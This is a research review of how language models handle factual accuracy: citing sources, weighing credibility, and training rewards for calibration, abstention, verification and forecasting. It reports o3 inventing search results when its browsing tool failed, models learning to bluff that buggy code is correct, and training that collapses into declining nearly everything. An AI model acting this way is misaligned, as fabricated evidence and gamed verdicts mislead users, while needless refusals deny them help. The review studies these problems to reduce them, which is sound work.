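On research questions, search reduced the rate of wrong references from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2 and from 38.6% to 7.0% for Opus 4.5. But even with search, the cited source did not support 51.6% of GPT-5.2's claims and 29.5% of Opus 4.5's. In one example, a model cited the SimpleQA paper for the claim that its questions cover "time-sensitive knowledge". The reference is accurate, but SimpleQA requires answers that do not change over time. A reader who checks only that the paper exists will trust the false claim more.

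One cause is that many research papers are available mainly as PDF files, which the models couldn't open from the links they found, so they couldn't check the details. Opus 4.5 cited encyclopaedias more often and GPT-5.2 cited research papers more often, which probably explains much of the difference between them. An encyclopaedia article is easier to represent accurately, but it may be a weaker source for a technical claim.

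The judge also made some errors. On about 120 claims, it agreed with human annotators 87.9% of the time about whether a source supported a claim, while the two annotators agreed with each other 92.5% of the time. It used roughly 1,500 words of evidence per claim, so it may have missed support elsewhere in a long paper. Such errors are too small to explain the fall in wrong references, but they make the exact level of unsupported claims less certain.

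Models also repeated some mistakes within a conversation, with between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first reply reappearing in later ones. A model generates each reply from the whole conversation so far, in which its own earlier citation looks much like any other text.

### When the document is wrong

A model can quote a real page accurately and still repeat a falsehood. When a page contradicts what the model learned in training, the right response depends on how reliable each source is. Suppose a model gives a claim a 20% probability, or odds of 1 to 4, and then finds a page that asserts it. If pages of that kind are nine times as likely to assert such a claim when it is true as when it is false, the odds become 9 to 4, or 69%. A second, equally reliable and independent page would raise the probability to 95%, while a copy of the first would leave it at 69%. If the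 first page instead came from a site that publishes true and false claims equally readily, the probability would stay at 20%.

This calculation doesn't include relevance, so a page can match the query perfectly and still deserve no weight. A retriever that ranks pages by closeness to the query therefore leaves most of the weighting to the model.

Early chat models were bad at judging when to trust retrieved text. In *When Do LLMs Need Retrieval Augmentation?*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2024) gave models passages that contained the correct answer, then the same passages with the answer replaced by "Tom", whatever the question was about. The instructions let each model rely on either the passage or its own knowledge. The models sensibly relied less on the passages when they had expressed more certainty beforehand, but they still relied on them heavily overall, whether or not the passages were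 correct.

A model's confidence is also an unreliable way to decide when it should overrule a document. In the same work, GPT-4 gave confident but wrong answers to 36.7% of a set of questions that people had typed into Google. If it had kept its own answer whenever it was confident, it would have rejected many passages that could have corrected it. These models date from 2023, but Xu and colleagues' more recent finding that misleading context can overturn consistently correct answers suggests that the weakness persists.

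To find out whether a model weighs credibility, researchers have to vary the source while keeping the claims equally believable. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) does this by attaching conflicting but equally plausible facts to newspapers, government bodies and social media. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) uses numerical estimates, which make it possible to measure how far one source moves a model's answer. If one source gives the value a, the others average c, and the model answers ŷ, its reliance on the first source is

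(ŷ − c) / (a − c).

If the first source gives 200, the others average 100 and the model answers 150, the result is 0.5. The researchers then change how the first source presents its estimate, how many others agree with it, and whether it discloses a conflict of interest. If a model weighs evidence well, its answer should move towards the others' average when the first source discloses a conflict of interest, but not just because an estimate has more polished wording.

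Asking a model to consider the credibility of its sources may not be enough to make its answers truer. *ConflictScore* (2026) reports a small trial on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, in which gpt-oss-20b rated the trustworthiness of the retrieved documents before rewriting its answers. Its score rose from 85.03 to 85.19, which is about one more good answer if the trial covered all 817 questions. The model may have been discounting poor sources already, or its ratings may have been too crude to help, but the result doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

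A source's credibility also depends on its date. In Kale's tests on facts that had recently changed, poor sources, including outdated pages, accounted for roughly 40–50% of the failures after a search. For example, a company's announcement of a chief executive who has since been replaced was accurate when published and came from the company itself, but it gives the wrong answer to who runs the company now. A general preference for official sources would not catch this error.

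The pages that a search returns are also not a fair sample of informed opinion. Many pages repeat popular myths, and anyone can publish a page in the hope that a model will find it. When most writers are wrong about a question, search can return the same misconception that the model learned in training, along with a source to cite for it.

### The same search with different models

Retrieval gives a model access to evidence, but the model still has to judge it, so models with the same access can differ widely in accuracy. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* compares models on questions typical of ChatGPT's users, all with web access. Of the claims made by o3, 12.7% were incorrect, compared with 4.5% for GPT-5-thinking. Correct claims per response were slightly lower for GPT-5-thinking, at 7.2 against 7.7, while the figures imply that incorrect claims fell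 from about 1.1 per response to about 0.3. GPT-5-thinking could not have achieved this by saying less unless it chose well what to leave out.

The grader in that comparison was a language model with web access, and it agreed with human reviewers on only 75% of claims. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to find errors that people had missed. The two models may also have searched differently, so better queries could explain part of the gap.

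*From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) comes closer to measuring how well models judge truth, because it asked them to find false statements in existing text instead of writing their own answers. Web search results helped five Qwen3 models detect, locate and correct the errors, and made them reply "uncertain" less often. The weaker models gained the most, but even with search they could do worse than the best models did without it. Search results can be incomplete or a poor match for the question, and weaker models have more trouble picking out what matters because doing so takes knowledge.

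A model also has to recognise when it has no evidence. OpenAI gave models tasks that required a browsing tool, then disabled the tool or made it return errors. o3 responded deceptively in 61% of cases, for example by inventing search results. GPT-5-thinking, which OpenAI had rewarded in training for admitting that it couldn't complete such tasks, did so in 11%. Rewards can also shape how a model handles the evidence it has, and some developers now use retrieved documents during training to check a model's claims.

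## Can rewards checked against evidence reduce false statements?

In RLHF, the reward is an estimate of people's approval, and people sometimes approve of false answers. Developers can instead compute the reward by comparing a model's answer with a known correct answer or with web pages. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness itself in a control experiment, answers became more accurate. But this kind of reward can also train a model to guess, depending on the reward for answering "I don't know".

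### Why guessing pays

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong or blank one. If a model's best answer has a 30% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.3 points on average and declining to answer earns 0. Guessing would still be better at 1%, so under this scoring a model should never decline.

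If a wrong answer instead loses a point, the same guess scores 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average, so declining is better. An answer with probability p of being right scores p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average, which is positive only when p is above 50%. A grader who wants the model to answer only above some other threshold t can deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, which is 3 points for a threshold of 75% and 9 points for 90%. Kalai and colleagues suggest stating the threshold in the instructions for each question, so that a single model can adapt to all of them.

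"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth may score that response lower than a passable answer containing false statements. The paper argues that adding a few hallucination tests won't help much while the best-known leaderboards reward guessing. Search doesn't remove the incentive either, because a model that finds nothing useful still gains by guessing.

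Models have to guess at many facts because those facts follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a model that has only been pre-trained to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates.

The arithmetic shows what an ideal test-taker would do, but not how many of today's hallucinations come from this incentive. A model can also respond sensibly to a penalty only if it can roughly estimate its own chance of being right. Experiments that change only the reward during training are better evidence.

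### Rewarding accurate confidence

One remedy lets the model answer every question but makes it state its confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, use the reward

o − (q − o)²,

where o is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. The part they subtract is the Brier score for a single answer. If the answer's true chance of being right is p, the average reward works out as

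p² − (q − p)².

The subtracted term is zero only when the stated confidence q equals the true probability p, so stating the true probability gives the highest average reward. If a model has a 30% chance of being right, stating 30% gives an average reward of 0.09, while stating 90% gives −0.27. When the stated confidence is accurate, the average reward is p², so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

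The point for correctness is essential because, with the Brier term alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving absurd answers at 0% confidence. Damani and colleagues also show that some other measures of calibration can't replace the Brier score. With a logarithmic score, an absurd answer at 0% confidence would earn 0, which is more than the 0.5 + log 0.5, or about −0.19, that an answer with a 50% chance of being right, stated at 50%, would earn on average.

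They trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require facts from two paragraphs, after removing one or both of those paragraphs from many of the examples. They then tested it on similar questions and on six other datasets. In the table, AUROC measures how well the model's stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

| | Correctness only | Correctness and Brier term |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers, similar questions | 63.0% | 62.1% |
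| Calibration error, similar questions | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| AUROC, similar questions | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Right answers, other datasets | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Calibration error, other datasets | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| AUROC, other datasets | 0.50 | 0.68 |

The model trained on correctness alone had a calibration error of 0.37, the same as a model that is right 63% of the time and always claims complete certainty. Its AUROC of 0.50 means that its confidence did not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Adding the Brier term made the confidence informative but barely changed the number of right answers. The calibration error of 0.21 on unfamiliar datasets is still large. The more recent *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the same reward but also uses the confidence the model expresses while it reasons.

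### A separate reward for "I don't know"

A well-calibrated model that always answers still makes false statements, although it assigns them low confidence. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains models to decline to answer instead, with a reward of +1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer.

Their training algorithm has the model attempt each question several times. It subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, divides by the group's standard deviation, and makes attempts with a positive result more likely. If three of ten attempts are right, six are wrong and one is "I don't know", the average reward is −0.3, so declining scores above average and becomes more likely. With six right, three wrong and one declined, the average is +0.3, so declining becomes less likely. The model can therefore learn when to decline without anyone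 labelling the questions it cannot answer.

Wei and colleagues compared this with a two-way reward, which gives −1 for both wrong answers and declining. If a group of attempts contains only wrong answers and refusals, they all get the same reward, so the model learns nothing from the difference between them. They trained on questions from the CRAG benchmark and used a language model to compare each answer with a reference answer. The table shows Llama-3.1-8B's average results on four sets of questions, with the declined share calculated as the remainder.

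| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without documents: before training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Without documents: two-way reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| Without documents: three-way reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| With documents: before training | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| With documents: two-way reward | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| With documents: three-way reward | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

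The two-way reward made the model stop declining to answer, as expected from the incentive argument. Without documents, the three-way reward mostly taught the model when to decline. The model gave slightly fewer right answers than before, but it was right on 60% of the questions it answered, up from 38%. With documents, it also gave more right answers than before, so it had learned to use the documents better. The two-way reward taught that skill too and led to even more right answers, but also to over twice as many wrong answers as the three-way reward.

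The reward for declining determines how confident a model should be before it answers. With a reward of −0.5, 0 or 0.5, it should answer when its chance of being right exceeds 25%, 50% or 75%, respectively. On CRAG with documents, models trained with these rewards declined 15.4%, 24.0% and 33.7% of questions. Raising the reward from −0.5 to 0 reduced wrong answers by 7.5 percentage points and right answers by only 1.1. Raising it from 0 to 0.5 reduced wrong answers by only 3.6 points and right answers by 6.1.

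The effect of the reward depends on how answers are checked. When Wei and colleagues used a simple rule instead of a language model to compare answers with the reference, the trained model gave no right answers and declined about 96% of the questions. This was probably because the rule rejected right answers that were worded differently from the reference, so the model was rarely rewarded for answering.

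### How training can collapse into always declining

*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that the same collapse can happen even when the checker is sound. Its reward is 1 for success, c for a safe fallback such as declining, and 0 for an error. With c = 0.5, this is the three-way reward on a different scale. A model that can solve few problems at the start of training gets more reward by declining than by trying. Once it declines almost every time, it makes too few attempts to learn to do better. A small Qwen3 model trained on mathematics with c = 0.4 ended up declining every training problem.

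Their alternative maximises

(1 − c) log S + c log(1 − E),

where S is the probability of success and E the probability of an error. The logarithm makes a very low S extremely costly. Take a model that succeeds 1% of the time, errs 1% of the time and declines the rest. With c = 0.4, turning one percentage point of refusals into successes raises the ordinary average reward by only 0.006, but it raises the new objective by 0.6 × log 2, or about 0.42. The small Qwen3 model trained this way solved 21% of the training problems and declined 58%.

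Arora and colleagues also trained a 4-billion-parameter model at five levels of caution, with a matching instruction in each prompt. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, switching from the boldest instruction to the most cautious cut wrong answers from 79.1% to 8.9% and right answers by 3.1 percentage points. The share of problems the model declined must therefore have risen by about 73 points. Under the boldest instruction it had solved at most about a fifth of the problems, so the cautious instruction made it much better at declining problems it would have got wrong, but did not help it solve more.

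In the game Minesweeper, the fallback was to avoid mines without finishing the board. A reward of 0.5 for doing this raised the success rate from 67.4% to 77.4% and cut errors from 17.0% to 6.0%. Arora and colleagues suggest that safer play led to positions that were easier to win from. They have not tested the method on coding agents or very long tasks.

The mathematics training also affected how the model handled unanswerable questions in areas such as history and medicine. Under the most cautious instruction, it scored 0.677 out of 1 for declining at the right times, compared with 0.590 for a general-purpose Qwen3 model of the same size.

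### Checking the claims in a long answer

A biography can contain dozens of claims, some true and some false, so a single mark for right, wrong or declined loses a lot of information. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, check the claims one by one, using a procedure called VeriScore. A language model splits the answer into claims, a program searches Google for evidence on each, and a language model decides whether the results support it. If F of the T claims are supported, the reward is

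F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μW.

The first term is close to precision, the share of claims that have support. The second rewards detail. W is meant to keep answers relevant. It is 1 if a language model picks the answer over one from the starting model, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ set how much detail and relevance count.

Precision alone favours short answers. An answer with ten claims, all supported, scores 0.91 on the first term, while one with 45 supported claims out of 50 scores 0.88. Adding the detail term with λ = 0.1 raises the totals to 1.15 and 1.27, so the longer answer scores higher. But rewarding detail encourages padding. In an early experiment, a model identified Leon Wildes as an immigration attorney, then filled its answer with correct facts about immigration law.

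Chen, Kulikov and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with several versions of the reward and tested it on six sets of questions. The last column shows how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the starting model's.

| Reward | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Precision | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 23.5 | 22.1 | 45.0% | – |
| Precision | 30.0 | 10.1 | 69.7% | 43.5% |
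| Precision and detail | 38.3 | 10.5 | 74.5% | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 29.0 | 10.8 | 68.1% | 54.4% |
| All three, λ = 0.1 | 44.2 | 17.0 | 67.0% | 45.7% |

The version with the highest precision got the lowest rating from GPT-4o because it added true but general statements that had little to do with the question. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues rewarded precision and relevance in their main model and left out the detail term.

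That model gave 23% more supported claims than before, although it answered from memory without seeing the pages used to check it. It may have become better at recalling what it learned in pre-training, or it may have chosen facts that are easier to get right. Counting claims can't distinguish between these explanations, because an obvious fact counts as much as an obscure one. No one checked the results by hand, because doing so costs an estimated $4 per long answer.

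### One verdict for the whole answer

In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) use a simpler check they call binary retrieval-augmented reward. Before training, they collect up to ten web pages for each question. During training, a program selects the eight passages that best match the question and the model's answer, and another language model checks the answer against them. The reward is 0 if it finds any contradiction and 1 otherwise.

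"I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it earns a reward of 1. An answer with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 on average, and even one with a 99% chance earns slightly less than declining. On its own, the reward would favour a model that never answers. A penalty for moving away from the starting model, like the one in RLHF, prevents this. When the penalty was too weak, the model wrote very short, uninformative answers.

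The reward also favours making fewer claims. If each claim independently has a 97% chance of passing, an answer with 30 claims passes 40% of the time and one with 14 passes 65% of the time.

Chen, Asai and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on short factual questions (PopQA) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA) to see what the model had learned. The shares of correct and declined answers below are calculated from the error rates and accuracies they report.

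| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA before training | 20% | 71% | 8% |
| PopQA after training | 18% | 27% | 55% |
| GPQA before training | 49% | 50% | 1% |
| GPQA after training | 44% | 28% | 28% |

Wrong answers fell from 60.6% to 27.6%, averaged over the two sets. When the researchers made the models answer every question, accuracy hardly changed, from 20.2% to 20.6% on PopQA and from 48.2% to 48.8% on GPQA. The models had gained little knowledge but had become much better at choosing when to answer.

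In long answers, the share of claims that were false or unsupported fell from 61.9% to 37.5%, a reduction of about 39%. Biographies shrank from an average of 30.0 claims to 13.6, but correct claims only fell from 8.8 to 8.6, so the claims the model dropped were mostly errors. The lenient reward, which ignores any claim that the passages don't mention, is unlikely to explain these results, because the evaluation required evidence for each claim.

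The training did little harm to other skills. The average score over ten tests of instruction following, knowledge, reasoning and coding rose from 61.6 to 62.2. On AlpacaEval, in which a language model judges the quality of open-ended answers, the score fell from 54.7 to 53.9. When the researchers used VeriScore as a graded reward instead, the AlpacaEval score fell from 54.7 to 42.2, and the answers became more general.

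That comparison is weaker evidence against claim-by-claim checking than it seems, because Chen, Asai and colleagues describe no relevance term in their graded reward. The other team had found that rewarding precision alone made answers worse in much the same way, and adding a relevance term fixed the problem in its experiments. A fair comparison would give both methods the same protection against vague or irrelevant answers.

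### Separating reasoning from the final answer

Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, reran both kinds of reward and got weaker results. Their score combines precision with the number of supported claims, up to a target number. Qwen3-8B's average score rose from 65.6 to 65.8 with the single verdict and fell to 65.2 with VeriScore. If the model had removed errors while keeping its correct claims, as in the original experiment, the score should have risen clearly. Different training questions or settings may explain the difference. Both rewards worked better on Llama-3.1-8B, raising its score from 61.5 to about 68.

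Their own method, calibration-aware generation, uses worked examples instead of a reward. They have a model reason through a question and answer it, then use VeriScore to check each reasoning step. They label steps with enough supported claims "reliable" and the rest "unreliable". GPT-5 then rewrites the answer to remove or soften whatever came from unreliable steps, without adding facts. Training on these examples teaches the model to label its own steps as it reasons and to leave the unreliable ones out of its answer.

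This raised the score to 69.1 for Qwen3-8B and 71.8 for Llama-3.1-8B. The labels appear to affect what the model writes, because its answers got longer when Luo and colleagues changed "unreliable" labels to "reliable". After the full training procedure, the final answers of Qwen3 models of three sizes were 56–63% shorter, while their reasoning shrank much less. A shorter answer with a higher score suggests that the model is choosing better what to include rather than being vague, though it omits details that some readers may want.

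Giving the model relevant documents still helped more than calibration-aware training. On two of the test sets, documents alone raised Qwen3-8B's average score from 55.6 to 78.8, while training alone raised it to 61.6. Using both raised it to 81.4. Training a model to leave out doubtful claims evidently can't make up for missing facts, but it still helps when the facts are available.

### When the reference pages are wrong

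These methods all treat some outside text as correct. If the pages collected for a question repeat the myth that knuckle cracking causes arthritis, the single-verdict reward gives 0 to an answer that denies the myth, because it contradicts the pages, and 1 to an answer that repeats it. Training then makes the false answer more likely in later conversations, where the user may see no source. When a model instead retrieves a bad page to answer a question, the user can at least inspect the page.

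The choice of pages can also add errors. Chen, Asai and colleagues searched Google using a stored answer to each question, apparently one that an OpenAI model had given to a user. If that answer was wrong, the search may have favoured pages with the same mistake.

The two kinds of check also fail differently when the evidence is incomplete. The single verdict accepts any claim that the passages don't mention, so invented details about an obscure person can earn full reward. VeriScore gives no credit for such details, but it also gives none for true facts that the search missed. Disputed claims are risky under both checks, because a page that takes the other side may count as a contradiction or leave the claim without clear support. A model can avoid this risk by saying nothing about the dispute, even when the evidence strongly favours one side.

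Tests of long answers can miss these problems because they also check answers against web pages. GPQA is a better check in this respect, since experts wrote its questions and answers. Wrong answers on GPQA fell from 50.0% to 28.3%, and that fall can't be the result of the training and the test sharing the same bad pages.

Wrong pages should do the most harm where the model is already unsure. If every attempt at a question gives the true answer, checking them against a false page gives them all a reward of 0, and the model learns nothing from them. If some attempts repeat the page's error or decline to answer, they earn more than the true ones, and the model becomes more likely to respond that way. Researchers could test this by replacing a known share of the training pages with false versions, then asking the trained model about the same facts without documents.

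## Does learning from tests and later events carry over to other claims?

A reward based on web pages can teach a model the errors in those pages. Some developers avoid this by basing the reward on outcomes that no writer controls, such as whether a program works, whether a proof passes a computer check, whether a predicted event happens, or how an experiment turns out. Only some claims can be checked this way. Running a sorting program can show that it is faulty, but no similar test can settle whether a treaty caused a war. How much this training helps a model judge truth in general depends on whether what the model learns carries over to claims that can't be tested this way.

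### What each verdict settles

A program that fails a sound unit test is wrong, but one that passes is only known to work on the input tested. Many faulty programs got past the evaluators in Wen and colleagues' experiment because they worked on the inputs tested.

A proof checker is stricter, because it confirms that every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps, and so covers all cases. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, which about 10,000 AI agents had found in 88 hours. It shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Because a computer checked the proof, nobody has to trust the agents to know that the theorem holds. But a checker can't confirm that a formal statement means what readers take it to mean. This theorem includes the outside force. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent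 Alpöge released a separate proof in November that covers fluids without one.

An event answers the question a forecaster was asked, but one event is weak evidence of whether the forecast was well judged, because events correctly given a 10% chance still happen about one time in ten. Laboratory experiments also involve chance and measurement error, and they show only what happened under particular conditions. A model rewarded for the measured strength of new materials, one of Silver and Sutton's examples, could learn which materials are strong in a testing machine without learning how they age in a bridge.

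### Bluffing where tests run out

Software tests can teach a model to bluff, because a test can show that a function is buggy but no test can confirm that it is correct. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) asked models whether short Python functions were correct. A model could answer "correct", or it could answer "buggy" and give a counterexample, an input on which the function fails, which a program would check. One function was supposed to compute the nth term of an arithmetic sequence but used n − 2 instead of n − 1. With a first term of 1 and a step of 2, the fifth term is 9, but the function returned 7, so that input was a valid counterexample.

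The model received a reward of r for a valid counterexample, 0 for an invalid one, and b for answering "correct". The researchers deliberately left "correct" answers unchecked, so each buggy function stood in for one whose bug a developer's tests had missed. If a fraction p of the model's counterexamples are valid, calling a buggy function buggy earns pr on average and calling it correct earns b. For one of the models, p was 0.735 before training. If both rewards were 1, calling a buggy function buggy would earn that model 0.735 on average and calling it correct would earn 1, so r had to exceed about 1.36 times b for the honest answer to earn more.

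Bottman and Oblomkov tested this rule on code, logic puzzles and school mathematics. When pr was greater than b, no training run ended with the model bluffing almost every time. Just below that threshold, some runs avoided this outcome because the model got better at finding valid counterexamples before bluffing took over. When the researchers rewarded counterexamples at random, with the same average reward at the start, getting better did not increase the model's reward, and every run below the threshold ended with the model bluffing almost every time.

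Rewarding models too much for finding bugs also did harm. When pr was three times b, the two code models recognised only 45% and 52% of correct programs as correct. On the logic puzzles, the right verdict could still be recovered by probing a collapsed model's internal activity. The change was mostly in what the model reported rather than in its ability to identify the right verdict, as with Liang and colleagues' shopping assistant.

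### Training on events

Forecasting is a good test of judgement because the answers can't be in a model's training text if the events happened after developers collected it. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on events. For each question, the model received news headlines from before a randomly chosen date in the betting period and output a probability. Its reward was the negative Brier score once the outcome was known. A second round added 100,000 questions that a program had generated.

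Chance makes these rewards noisy. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and we compare a forecast of 70% with one of 90%. The overconfident forecast scores better whenever the event happens, which is 70% of the time. The accurate forecast reliably scores better only over many such questions, with an average Brier score of 0.21 against 0.25 (lower is better).

A common training algorithm, GRPO, can make this problem worse. Like Wei and colleagues' algorithm, it compares each attempt's score with its group's average and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. If the group contains just these two forecasts, the better one always gets +1 and the worse one −1. The 90% forecast then averages +0.4, so training favours it. Without the division, its occasional large losses keep their full size, and it averages −0.02. A model trained with standard GRPO put 39.3% of its forecasts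 below 10% or above 90%, compared with 7.9% when Turtel and colleagues removed the division.

They tested the trained models on 1,265 later questions. Always answering 50% would give a Brier score of 0.25.

| | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Model before outcome training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| Trained with GRPO, without the division | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| Trained with another algorithm (ReMax), seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
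| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Training closed about two-fifths of the gap between the original model and the market. Better calibration probably explains only part of this improvement, so the model also seems to have become better at distinguishing events that would happen from those that wouldn't. Combining seven forecasts slightly inflates the ReMax result, because averaging cancels some noise.

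Another drawback of training on yes-or-no questions is that bad reasoning often leads to the right answer by luck. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) used language models to turn about 248,000 news articles into 52,183 open-ended questions, such as who would become Ukraine's next prime minister. Their 8-billion-parameter model, OpenForecaster8B, gave an answer and a probability.

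They began with Damani and colleagues' reward, under which an answer with a 10% chance of being right gets only 0.01 on average. Because attempting an answer added so little reward, the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence in about 40% of cases. Adding an extra point for a right answer raised the average to 0.11 and cut these responses to about 4%. The extra point doesn't depend on the stated confidence, so the best confidence to state stays the same. On their test questions, the trained model had a better Brier score than GPT-OSS-120B, a model about 15 times its size.

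### Keeping the answers out

A forecasting test doesn't measure forecasting if the answer has leaked. Search engines can leak it by returning old pages that someone has since updated. The question itself can also contain the answer, as over 40% of the questions that Chandak and colleagues had selected initially did, word for word. When they left these questions in, training made the model worse at forecasting. They rewrote or removed them, used a news archive that nobody could edit later, and gave the model only articles published at least a month before the outcome. Their test questions concerned events from May to August 2025, after the release of the model they started from.

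The choice of questions can also leak information. If a question about whether something will happen by the end of the decade has already been resolved, the answer is probably yes, because a "no" can't be confirmed until the deadline. Turtel and colleagues therefore tested their models only on questions whose scheduled closing date had passed. They also showed each training question only once, because repetition lets a model memorise outcomes.

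*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) gives an idea of how much leakage could matter. GPT-4o, without special training or search, had a Brier score of 0.183 on 568 Metaculus questions resolved between 2019 and 2025, some of them probably covered in its training text. Leaving out the questions that three models had all answered correctly with extreme confidence worsened its score to 0.242, hardly better than the 0.25 it would get by always answering 50%. This filter exaggerates the effect because it also removes questions that were simply easy. With the same questions removed, the human forecasters' score went from 0.084 to 0.100.

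The safest method is to ask about events that haven't happened yet. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a system that trains agents this way. Every day, the agents search for evidence on open questions, and they receive rewards when the events resolve. The paper reports that forecasts improved over consecutive days of training.

### AI systems against human forecasters

ForecastBench, a continuously updated test, also uses unresolved questions to compare AI systems with superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. In April 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reported that superforecasters led by 0.017 Brier points, equivalent to about a year of AI progress. By July, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found that several systems were no longer statistically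 distinguishable from superforecasters. The top system, from Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction platforms.

The human forecasts are a weak basis for this comparison. The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, so the institute has to adjust for differences in difficulty between the questions they answered and newer ones. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' work, objects in its response, *Not So Fast*, that they had worked largely alone and updated their predictions little, although discussion and updating are central to their method.

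Systems may also do well by copying the market prices they are shown. Dominus (2026) found in *The Copier Line* that none of the 527 forecasters tested by 11 August had reliably beaten those prices. This makes a high rank weaker evidence of independent judgement, but it doesn't show that people forecast better than machines, because the 527 include the superforecasters' median.

A more recent comparison had a similar result. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question in Metaculus's summer 2026 tournament. The difference was far from statistically significant, and a year earlier it had been about 20 points.

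AI forecasting is therefore close to the best human level on questions like these. But the leading systems combine search, several models and elaborate procedures, so their rank doesn't show how much training on outcomes contributed. Turtel and colleagues provide better evidence of the effect of training because they compared one model before and after it.

### What mathematics training does to other answers

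Much of the training that relies on automatic verdicts uses mathematics and code. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four small models on about 40,000 competition problems, with a reward of 1 for the right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". The models became much less likely to decline problems that had no answer. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, declined 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% after. In one problem, the solver must find the number erased from a list of consecutive integers, given the average of the rest. The researchers had deleted the statement that the list starts at 1. A trained model assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

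They then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, for which only "I don't know" earned the reward.

| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Ordinary problems only | With 10% unanswerable |
|---|---|---|
| Declined, unanswerable word problems | 8% | 85% |
| Declined, unanswerable factual questions | 9% | 99% |
| Right, school mathematics | 90% | 85% |
| Right, AMC competition problems | 57% | 50% |

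Training on mathematics evidently changed how the model handled factual questions, such as where all the aliens live. But every factual question in the test was unanswerable, so a model that declined all factual questions would have scored 100%. The result shows that caution carried over to factual questions, but not that the model could tell which facts it knew.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen3-4B on a mixture of tasks, including trivia questions and unanswerable mathematics. For short answers, the reward was 1 for a right answer, 0.1 for a refusal and 0 for a wrong answer. On new questions from the same trivia collection, right answers rose from 33.7% to 45.4%. On SimpleQA, which was not used in training, wrong answers fell from 70.6% to 13.0%, but right answers also fell, from 2.7% to 1.8%,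 and the model declined about 85% of the questions. Refusing was sensible, since it earned more on average than an answer with less than a 10% chance of being right, but it added no knowledge.

Results for other reasoning models are more mixed. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared released reasoning models with versions that don't reason at length before answering. DeepSeek-R1, which learned from worked examples before reinforcement learning, got 28.5% of SimpleQA right, against 23.8% for its counterpart. Three other models trained this way also improved slightly. Models trained by reinforcement learning alone mostly got worse, and one, MiMo-7B-RL-Zero, fell from 45.4% to 15.5% on trivia. These figures count only right answers, so a fall could mean more refusals, unfinished answers or false statements. The models also differed in more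 than their training method.

### Why it might happen, and whether it still does

The simplest explanation is that the reward encourages guessing, and Shi and colleagues' remedy worked by changing just that.

Yao and colleagues also found that some models repeat the same reasoning until they run out of space, and some give a final answer that contradicts their reasoning. For example, one model concluded that Freddie Keppard had founded a jazz group, then answered Fred Hager. But in the model trained by reinforcement learning alone, repetition appeared in 17.8% of wrong SimpleQA answers and contradiction in 4.6%, so most of its errors need another explanation.

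Calibration may also get worse. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue that raising accuracy and reducing calibration error push a model's parameters in conflicting directions. Their method trains the two separately, and in tests on mathematics and code it improved calibration while matching the accuracy of ordinary training. Yao and colleagues suggest that some training erases a model's internal signs of uncertainty. Their evidence is doubtful, because nearly all the probe accuracies they report are identical to the same models' trivia scores, which looks like a copying error.

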